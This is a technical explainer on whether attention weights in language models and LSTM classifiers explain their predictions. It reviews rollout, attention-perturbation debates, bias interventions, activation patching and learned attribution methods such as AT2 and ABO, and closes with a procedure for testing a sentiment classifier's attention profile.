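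The original evidence for rollout came from a small six-layer model that had to predict whether a missing verb was singular or plural. Abnar and Zuidema replaced one word at a time with an unknown token, measured the effect on the correct answer, and compared these effects with the scores from rollout and plain attention. For the last layer, the rank correlation was 0.71 with rollout and 0.29 with plain attention. Plain attention in the first layer did almost as well as rollout, at 0.69, probably because little information had mixed between positions by then.

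Rollout's advantage over plain attention nearly vanished on film reviews. For a version of DistilBERT fine-tuned on SST-2, the correlation between the scores and the output's sensitivity to each token was 0.13 with rollout and 0.09 with plain attention, on 100 reviews. Both correlations are weak, so neither method shows much about what influenced the classifier.

Both of these models lack a causal mask. Abnar and Zuidema warn that rollout favours the first tokens when a model has one, and recommend correcting for the number of tokens each position can attend to. *AtMan* (2023) tried rollout on models with a causal mask and found large artefacts at the last image positions. On SQuAD, a set of questions about text passages, rollout found the relevant text with a mean average precision of 23.1, compared with 73.7 for a method that changes the attention to each token and measures the effect on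 the answer.

Rollout also gives only one set of scores per prompt, regardless of the output being explained. For a review that praises the acting and criticises the plot, it would give the same scores whether the output being explained was *positive* or *negative*.

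## Changing the attention weights to see whether the prediction changes

If a model predicts a label because of its attention to part of the prompt, moving that attention elsewhere should change the label. Researchers first debated this test in 2019, in work on classifiers for film reviews and other texts. In later experiments on language models, whether the label changed depended on which tokens received the attention.

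### The dispute over text classifiers

The classifiers of 2019 were recurrent networks called LSTMs, which read a text word by word in both directions and compute a hidden state $h_t$ for each word. A single attention layer averages the hidden states, and a learned vector $w$ turns the average into a probability:

$$\hat y = \sigma\Big(\sum_t a_t\,(w \cdot h_t)\Big)$$

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, kept the hidden states fixed and changed only the attention weights $a_t$. They shuffled each text's weights among its words 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. This change was small for many texts, even when one word had held most of the attention. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the output by no more than 0.01, and often found some. In one negative film review, the search shifted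 attention from *waste* to *was*, but the predicted probability of a positive review stayed at 0.01.

The formula shows why such alternatives are easy to find. Each word contributes a single number, $w \cdot h_t$, and the prediction depends only on the weighted average of these numbers. If three words have the values 4, 2 and 0, the weights (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0) both give an average of 2. The reviews in IMDb, a collection of longer film reviews, have 179 tokens on average, so many different sets of weights can give the same average.

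Jain and Wallace also compared attention with two other measures of importance, the gradient for each word and the change in the output when they left the word out. On SST, the sentence collection behind SST-2, the average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was about 0.35 with gradients and 0.30 with leaving words out. On IMDb it was 0.44 and 0.34. When they replaced the LSTM with an encoder that processes each word separately, the correlation with gradients rose to about 0.60 on SST and 0.67 on IMDb. Attention is evidently a better guide to the importance of individual words when the hidden states contain nothing from neighbouring words.

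The one clear exception was on hospital notes, where shuffling the weights had a large effect when the classifier had predicted diabetes. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in these notes are very strong indicators, so moving weight away from them leaves the classifier with little other evidence.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that the original explanation isn't false just because another set of weights gives the same prediction ("existence does not entail exclusivity"). They also objected that Jain and Wallace had picked new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them.

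They therefore trained complete models to make the same predictions as the original with attention as different as possible. They measured the distance between attention weights on a scale from 0 to about 0.69. On IMDb, a model at a distance of 0.41 had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.906, against 0.902 for the original. On SST, a model at a distance of 0.65, close to the maximum, had an F1 score of 0.811, against 0.831 for the original. This stricter test confirmed that models with very different attention can make nearly the same predictions.

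The attention layer barely mattered on SST. A model that gave every word the same weight scored 0.822, so we can't learn much about attention in general by changing the weights on these sentences. Even so, eight models trained from different random starting points attended to similar words.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's main evidence for attention comes from giving the weights to a much simpler classifier that processes every word without its context.

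| Weights used by the simple classifier | F1 on SST | F1 on IMDb |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the original LSTM | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from the model trained to differ | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original LSTM's weights pick out words that are informative on their own. But the low score in the last row doesn't show that the alternative weights misrepresent the model that produced them. An LSTM that attends to *was* can use information about *waste* stored in the hidden state at that position, while the simple classifier gets only the word *was*.

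The two papers disagree more about what counts as an explanation than about the facts. Jain and Wallace want the attended words to be responsible for the output, while Wiegreffe and Pinter accept attention as one plausible account among several. A reader who wants to know which part of a prompt drove a label needs the first kind of explanation, and neither paper shows that attention provides it. Serrano and Smith tested this more directly in the same year by removing tokens and measuring how soon the decision changed. According to *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021), attention combined with its gradient predicted importance better than attention alone.

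The argument about mixed hidden states applies even more to today's language models, which mix information between positions in dozens of layers. The numbers from the LSTMs do not apply to these models, because attention in the LSTMs fed directly into the prediction, whereas changing a weight in a transformer alters the input to every later layer. Shuffling the weights could also move the attention sink's large weight to a word with a much longer value vector.

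A single transformer head also has less freedom than the LSTM's attention layer. Two sets of weights give the same head output only if

$$\sum_j (a'_j - a_j)\, v_j = 0$$

In Llama-3.1-8B, a head's value vectors have 128 dimensions, so the 24 value vectors in a short prompt will normally be linearly independent. Any change in the attention weights then changes the head's output. The gap between the two label scores is a single number, so it can stay the same even when the output changes.

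### Raising attention on function words

Average attention can be nearly the same whether a language model succeeds or fails. In *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), researchers told a model not to use a word that it would otherwise very likely have used. At the point of decision, the mention of the word in the instruction received 1.1% of the attention when the model used the word anyway and 1.2% when it complied. The words "Do not" received 0.6% in both cases. These are averages over heads, so a few heads could still have differed.

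Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, intervened on the weights themselves. They added a number $B_j$ to the attention scores before the softmax:

$$a'_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij} + B_j}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im} + B_m}}$$

$B_j$ was up to 2 for articles, prepositions and punctuation, and 0 for all other tokens. The models processed Wikipedia text with $B_j$ applied in every head and layer. If attention to these function words helps a model keep track of earlier text, increasing that attention should improve the model's performance.

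| Model | Random samples of text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10 | No significant improvement |
| OPT-1.3B | 5 | 1.6 points better on average at distances of 10–30 tokens, 0.3 points worse at 40–90 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 | No significant improvement |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2 | Up to 5.0 points worse |

These results are weak evidence against the idea that attention to function words is what limits these models. All four models are small, and the Llama models were tested on only two samples. The largest harm in Llama-3.2-3B came with a bias of 0.1, which can raise a weight by at most 11%, so it may be due to chance. Dangal and Shakya also don't say what the percentage points measure, and they use "degradation" both for the decline of attention with distance and for worse predictions.

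It is also unclear how much the attention shifted. With a bias of 2, Dangal and Shakya report that attention increased by 16% in OPT-1.3B and 24% in Llama-3.2-1B, but they checked only tokens five positions back. A bias of 2 multiplies a token's weight by 7.4 before the softmax rescales the row. If function words held 20% of a head's attention, their share would rise to 65%, far more than the reported increase. The reported starting values are almost equal to the averages for all tokens at that distance, so the figures may include tokens without the bias.

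Dangal and Shakya base their second argument on a memory test, in which they placed four facts with invented names in a text and checked whether the model ranked the right name above the other three. When the fact was 80 tokens back, OPT-1.3B succeeded in 84% of trials and Llama-3.2-1B in 58.5%. Attention at that distance had fallen by 82% in OPT and 90% in Llama, so the model that lost more attention did worse. That is what one would expect from the attention curves, though Dangal and Shakya consider it the opposite. A better objection to the curves is that both models succeeded more often at longer distances, although the spacing between the facts changed too.

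Dangal and Shakya conclude that function words matter because of what their hidden states contain rather than how much attention they receive. The evidence that commas store sentiment fits this view. However, the attention bias they applied affected every layer, so it could also have changed what the function words collected from earlier text, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

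One of their measurements also shows how badly the first token can distort an average. They plotted attention against the distance between two tokens, averaged over all heads and layers. In Llama-3.2-1B, average attention at 95 tokens was 13% of its level at five tokens, but at exactly 100 tokens it jumped to 367%. The same figure jumped from 19% to 257% in OPT-1.3B and from 9% to 85% in GPT-2.

Dangal and Shakya trace this to samples where the token 100 positions back was the first token of the text, and they left that distance out of their analysis. If the first token gets 60% of the attention, one such sample in fifteen is enough to produce the Llama figure.

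Adding a bias to the attention scores works much better when the chosen tokens contain the answer. In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (NeurIPS 2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues put three contradictory passwords in a long text and asked a model for the password. The model initially answered with the first one, "Yin". As they raised the attention scores of the sentence containing the second, "Vin", its probability rose from about 14% to about 40% and the model's answer switched to "Vin". Attention can therefore determine an output, although raising it for a whole class of words may not help.

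### Blocking, replacing and deleting

To learn whether a bin affects a film-review label, an experimenter needs a measure that keeps the choice of label apart from the tendency to answer with a label at all. A suitable one is the gap

$$g = \log p(\textit{positive}) - \log p(\textit{negative})$$

In the earlier example, the probability of *positive* rises from 0.016 to 0.72, but $g$ stays at 1.39 because *positive* keeps four fifths of the label probability.

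To block attention from one position to another, the experimenter sets the corresponding attention scores to minus infinity, as the causal mask does for later tokens. Blocking only the final position's attention to a bin tests whether the final position collects information directly from it. Blocking attention to the bin from all later positions also stops information from reaching the final position indirectly, such as by first being copied to a comma's position.

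Blocking a bin also raises the remaining weights, as removing the first token does. In the invented head with 60% on the first token, blocking the first of eight bins multiplies the other weights by 2.7, while blocking any other bin multiplies them by only 1.06. A bin with a large share of the attention can therefore seem important just because blocking it raises the other weights so much. The experimenter can prevent this by subtracting the bin's weighted value vectors from the head's output and leaving the other weights unchanged.

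**Replacing hidden states.** This is the swap test described above for commas, with hidden states from a second prompt that has the opposite label. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) calls this an interchange intervention. The effect is easiest to read as a fraction of the whole difference between the prompts:

$$r = \frac{g_{\text{original}} - g_{\text{patched}}}{g_{\text{original}} - g_{\text{second}}}$$

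"This film is a delight. Sentiment:" and "This film is a bore. Sentiment:" make a good pair if *delight* and *bore* are one token each. Before the first layer, replacing the vector for *delight* gives $r = 1$ and replacing the one for the final colon gives $r = 0$, since the colon is the same in both prompts. After the last layer, these values are swapped, so the last bin necessarily has a large effect in late layers, as with conductance. Replacing vectors at the layers in between shows when the information reaches the colon.

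**Deleting or swapping text.** *Behind the [MASK]* (2026), a study of a prompt-based classifier for dementia, uses two scores for the words that seem most important:

$$\Delta_{\text{del}} = P_{\text{original}} - P_{\text{masked}}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{ins}} = P_{\text{restored}} - P_{\text{masked start}}$$

$P$ is the probability of the predicted class, dementia. The deletion score measures how much $P$ falls when the chosen words are masked, and the insertion score measures how much it rises when they are restored. If the starting input masks only these words, the two scores are equal. The insertion score adds information only when other words are masked too, because it then shows how much the chosen words raise $P$ without those other words.

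Swapping *delight* for *bore* is usually more informative than deleting *delight*. The sentence stays natural and the same length, and the result shows which label the word makes more likely. The experiments that moved demonstrations also kept the text natural, but they changed what each part of the prompt could attend to.

### Learning scores from interventions

Testing every word of every prompt takes many runs of the model. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, use deletion tests to learn which heads' attention to trust. Their method, AT2, gives each head one coefficient $\beta_{lh}$ and scores a word or sentence $s$ as

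$$\tau_s = \sum_{l,h} \beta_{lh}\, A_s^{l,h}$$

where $A_s^{l,h}$ is the attention mass on $s$ while the model produces its answer. To find the coefficients, they delete random parts of many training prompts and record the probability of the original answer. They fit $\beta$ so that adding up the scores of the remaining parts predicts these probabilities. For a new prompt, AT2 needs only the attention weights.

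Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that AT2 is about as reliable as methods that run many deletions for every prompt, and takes several times less computation. A plain average over heads was quite inaccurate in some settings, because it gives the same weight to heads that attend to relevant text and heads that don't. For example, when Phi-3.5-mini answered a question about the length of a field goal, one head attended to the three relevant distances, while two others attended to apparently unrelated text.

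The same idea could help when a binned profile has two tall bars because it averages an inactive head with one that determines the label. If the coefficients are learned from deletions, the inactive head's coefficient should be close to zero, leaving only the other head's bar. However, a head can still get a large coefficient because it attends to positions that influence the prediction through other heads.

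Zhang and colleagues learn scores for each prompt separately, with a method called attention bias optimization (ABO). ABO gives every token $i$ a bias $\alpha_i$, shared by all heads and layers, and minimises

$$-\log p_{\text{bias}}(y \mid x, \alpha) + \lambda \sum_i \sigma(\alpha_i)$$

The first term rewards biases that make the target answer $y$ more likely, and the second penalises large biases, so only useful tokens should keep them. The learned biases are the importance scores.

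To compare the methods, they hid a password in irrelevant text and measured what percentage of each method's total score fell on the password sentence, the system prompt and the question. These are the results for Llama-2-7B.

| Method | 1,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Same score for every token | 7.5 | 1.9 |
| Size of the gradient | 11.5 | 2.3 |
| Input times gradient | 12.2 | 1.7 |
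| AtMan (changes attention to each token) | 19.9 | 4.3 |
| AT2 | 21.2 | 6.6 |
| ABO | 41.8 | 18.8 |

ABO did best by a wide margin, but even its scores fell mostly on irrelevant text. In this table, Zhang and colleagues compare ABO with other methods that use attention, but not with plain attention weights, which are what a binned profile shows.

They describe the older methods as collapsing on long inputs. Part of the fall comes from the measure, since the relevant text makes up a smaller share of a longer prompt. Compared with giving every token an equal score, AT2's result rises from 2.8 to 3.5 times as high on longer prompts and ABO's from 5.6 to 10 times, while the result from using the size of the gradient falls from 1.5 to 1.2 times. The measure also favours methods that give most tokens a score near zero, which ABO's penalty encourages. AT2 could rank the right sentence first and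 still have most of its total score spread across thousands of small scores elsewhere.

A second test avoids this problem because it uses only the ranking. Zhang and colleagues deleted the lowest-scoring tokens from long question-answering prompts. With 95% of the tokens deleted, Qwen3-14B answered 51% of the questions correctly when the tokens were ranked by ABO, 36% when ranked by AT2 and 10% when ranked by gradient size. With half the tokens deleted, accuracy was between 79% and 82% for all three methods.

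ABO finds the tokens that would raise the probability of a chosen answer if they received more attention, which may not be the tokens the model relied on. For a review that praises the acting and criticises the plot, ABO with *positive* as the target should highlight the praise even if the model answered *negative*. Zhang and colleagues also warn that the scores can vary between runs.

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) includes a comparison closer to the film-review profile. It masks the top-ranked tokens in IMDb reviews given to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and compares the last token's attention, attention rollout, several gradient methods and its own method, which traces the correct answer's score back to the input. Its own method performed best on all three of the paper's datasets. ABO's developers also found their own method best, and so did Cunningham and Muça Cirone in their removal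 tests of contribution weights. Each group chose its own test, so the size of these advantages is uncertain. The evidence for *Matryoshka attribution*, which learns scores for components inside the model, is more independent because one version ranked first on a public leaderboard with a secret test set.

### Checking one tall bin

Suppose a profile of zero-shot film-review prompts has one tall bin. The following procedure combines the tests above to check whether the attention in that bin causes the predicted label.

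1. Record $g$ and, separately, the total probability of the two label words.
2. Recompute the profile from the final-token row, with the first token in a bar of its own. Choose a low bin of the same length for comparison.
3. Rewrite the opinion words in the tall bin so that they favour the other label, keeping the number of tokens the same. Do the same in the low bin and compare the changes in $g$.
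4. Go back to the original text. Remove what the final position collects from the tall bin, in every layer, without rescaling the other weights. Repeat this for the low bin.
5. Average the results over a few hundred reviews, with a margin of error. Reverse the sign of $g$ for negative reviews so that the two classes don't cancel out.

A bin matters if changing it moves $g$ clearly more than changing the low bin does. The combination of the two tests shows how.

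| Rewriting the words | Removing the attention | Most likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Large effect | Large effect | The words influence the label, and the final position collects information from them directly |
| Large effect | Small effect | The words influence the label through other positions, or other heads take over |
| Small effect | Large effect | The bin holds a summary of other text, or the model needs it as a sink |
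| Small effect | Small effect | The tall bar says little about the choice of label |

When removing the attention to a bin is the only change that has a large effect, swapping the bin's hidden states can show whether the bin holds a summary or is an attention sink, as it does for a comma.

In the profile by Yang and colleagues, the last bin often contains only "Sentiment:", which has no opinion words to rewrite. Removing the final position's attention to this bin also stops later heads from copying the task vector. Since that vector mainly makes both label words more likely, the total label probability should fall even if the bin contains no information about the review. A large fall in the average $g$ would be better evidence that the key heads collect information about the review there.

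A prompt with missing words can change the prediction because the text no longer makes sense. Substituted words or symbols can also have effects of their own. In one experiment, Dangal and Shakya replaced function words with line breaks, and they acknowledge that a line break has a structural meaning. In Llama-2-7B, a line break can also become an attention sink, which would shift the attention of every later token.

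Removing attention completely can also push the hidden states outside their usual range. A more gradual version subtracts a constant from the bin's scores. Subtracting 0.69 halves the bin's weights before rescaling, so a bin with 60% of the attention drops to 43% after it. An effect is more credible if $g$ changes steadily as the constant grows than if it appears only when the attention is gone. This version also rescales the other weights, so it needs the same comparison with a low bin.

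**Backup components.** When one head loses its information, a later head may supply it instead. Suppose that head A adds 2 to $g$ and head B normally adds nothing, but B adds 1.5 when A's contribution is missing. Removing A's attention to the bin then lowers $g$ by only 0.5, and the bin looks unimportant. To measure how much A contributed in the original run, the experimenter can hold B's output at its original value, which gives the full drop of 2. The drop of 0.5 shows how much the prediction depends on that attention when the rest of the model can adjust.

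The text can have the same kind of redundancy. In "A delight from start to finish, and beautifully acted", either half is enough for a positive label, so changing just one may barely change $g$. Changing both, or keeping only one, shows whether each half could have decided the label alone.
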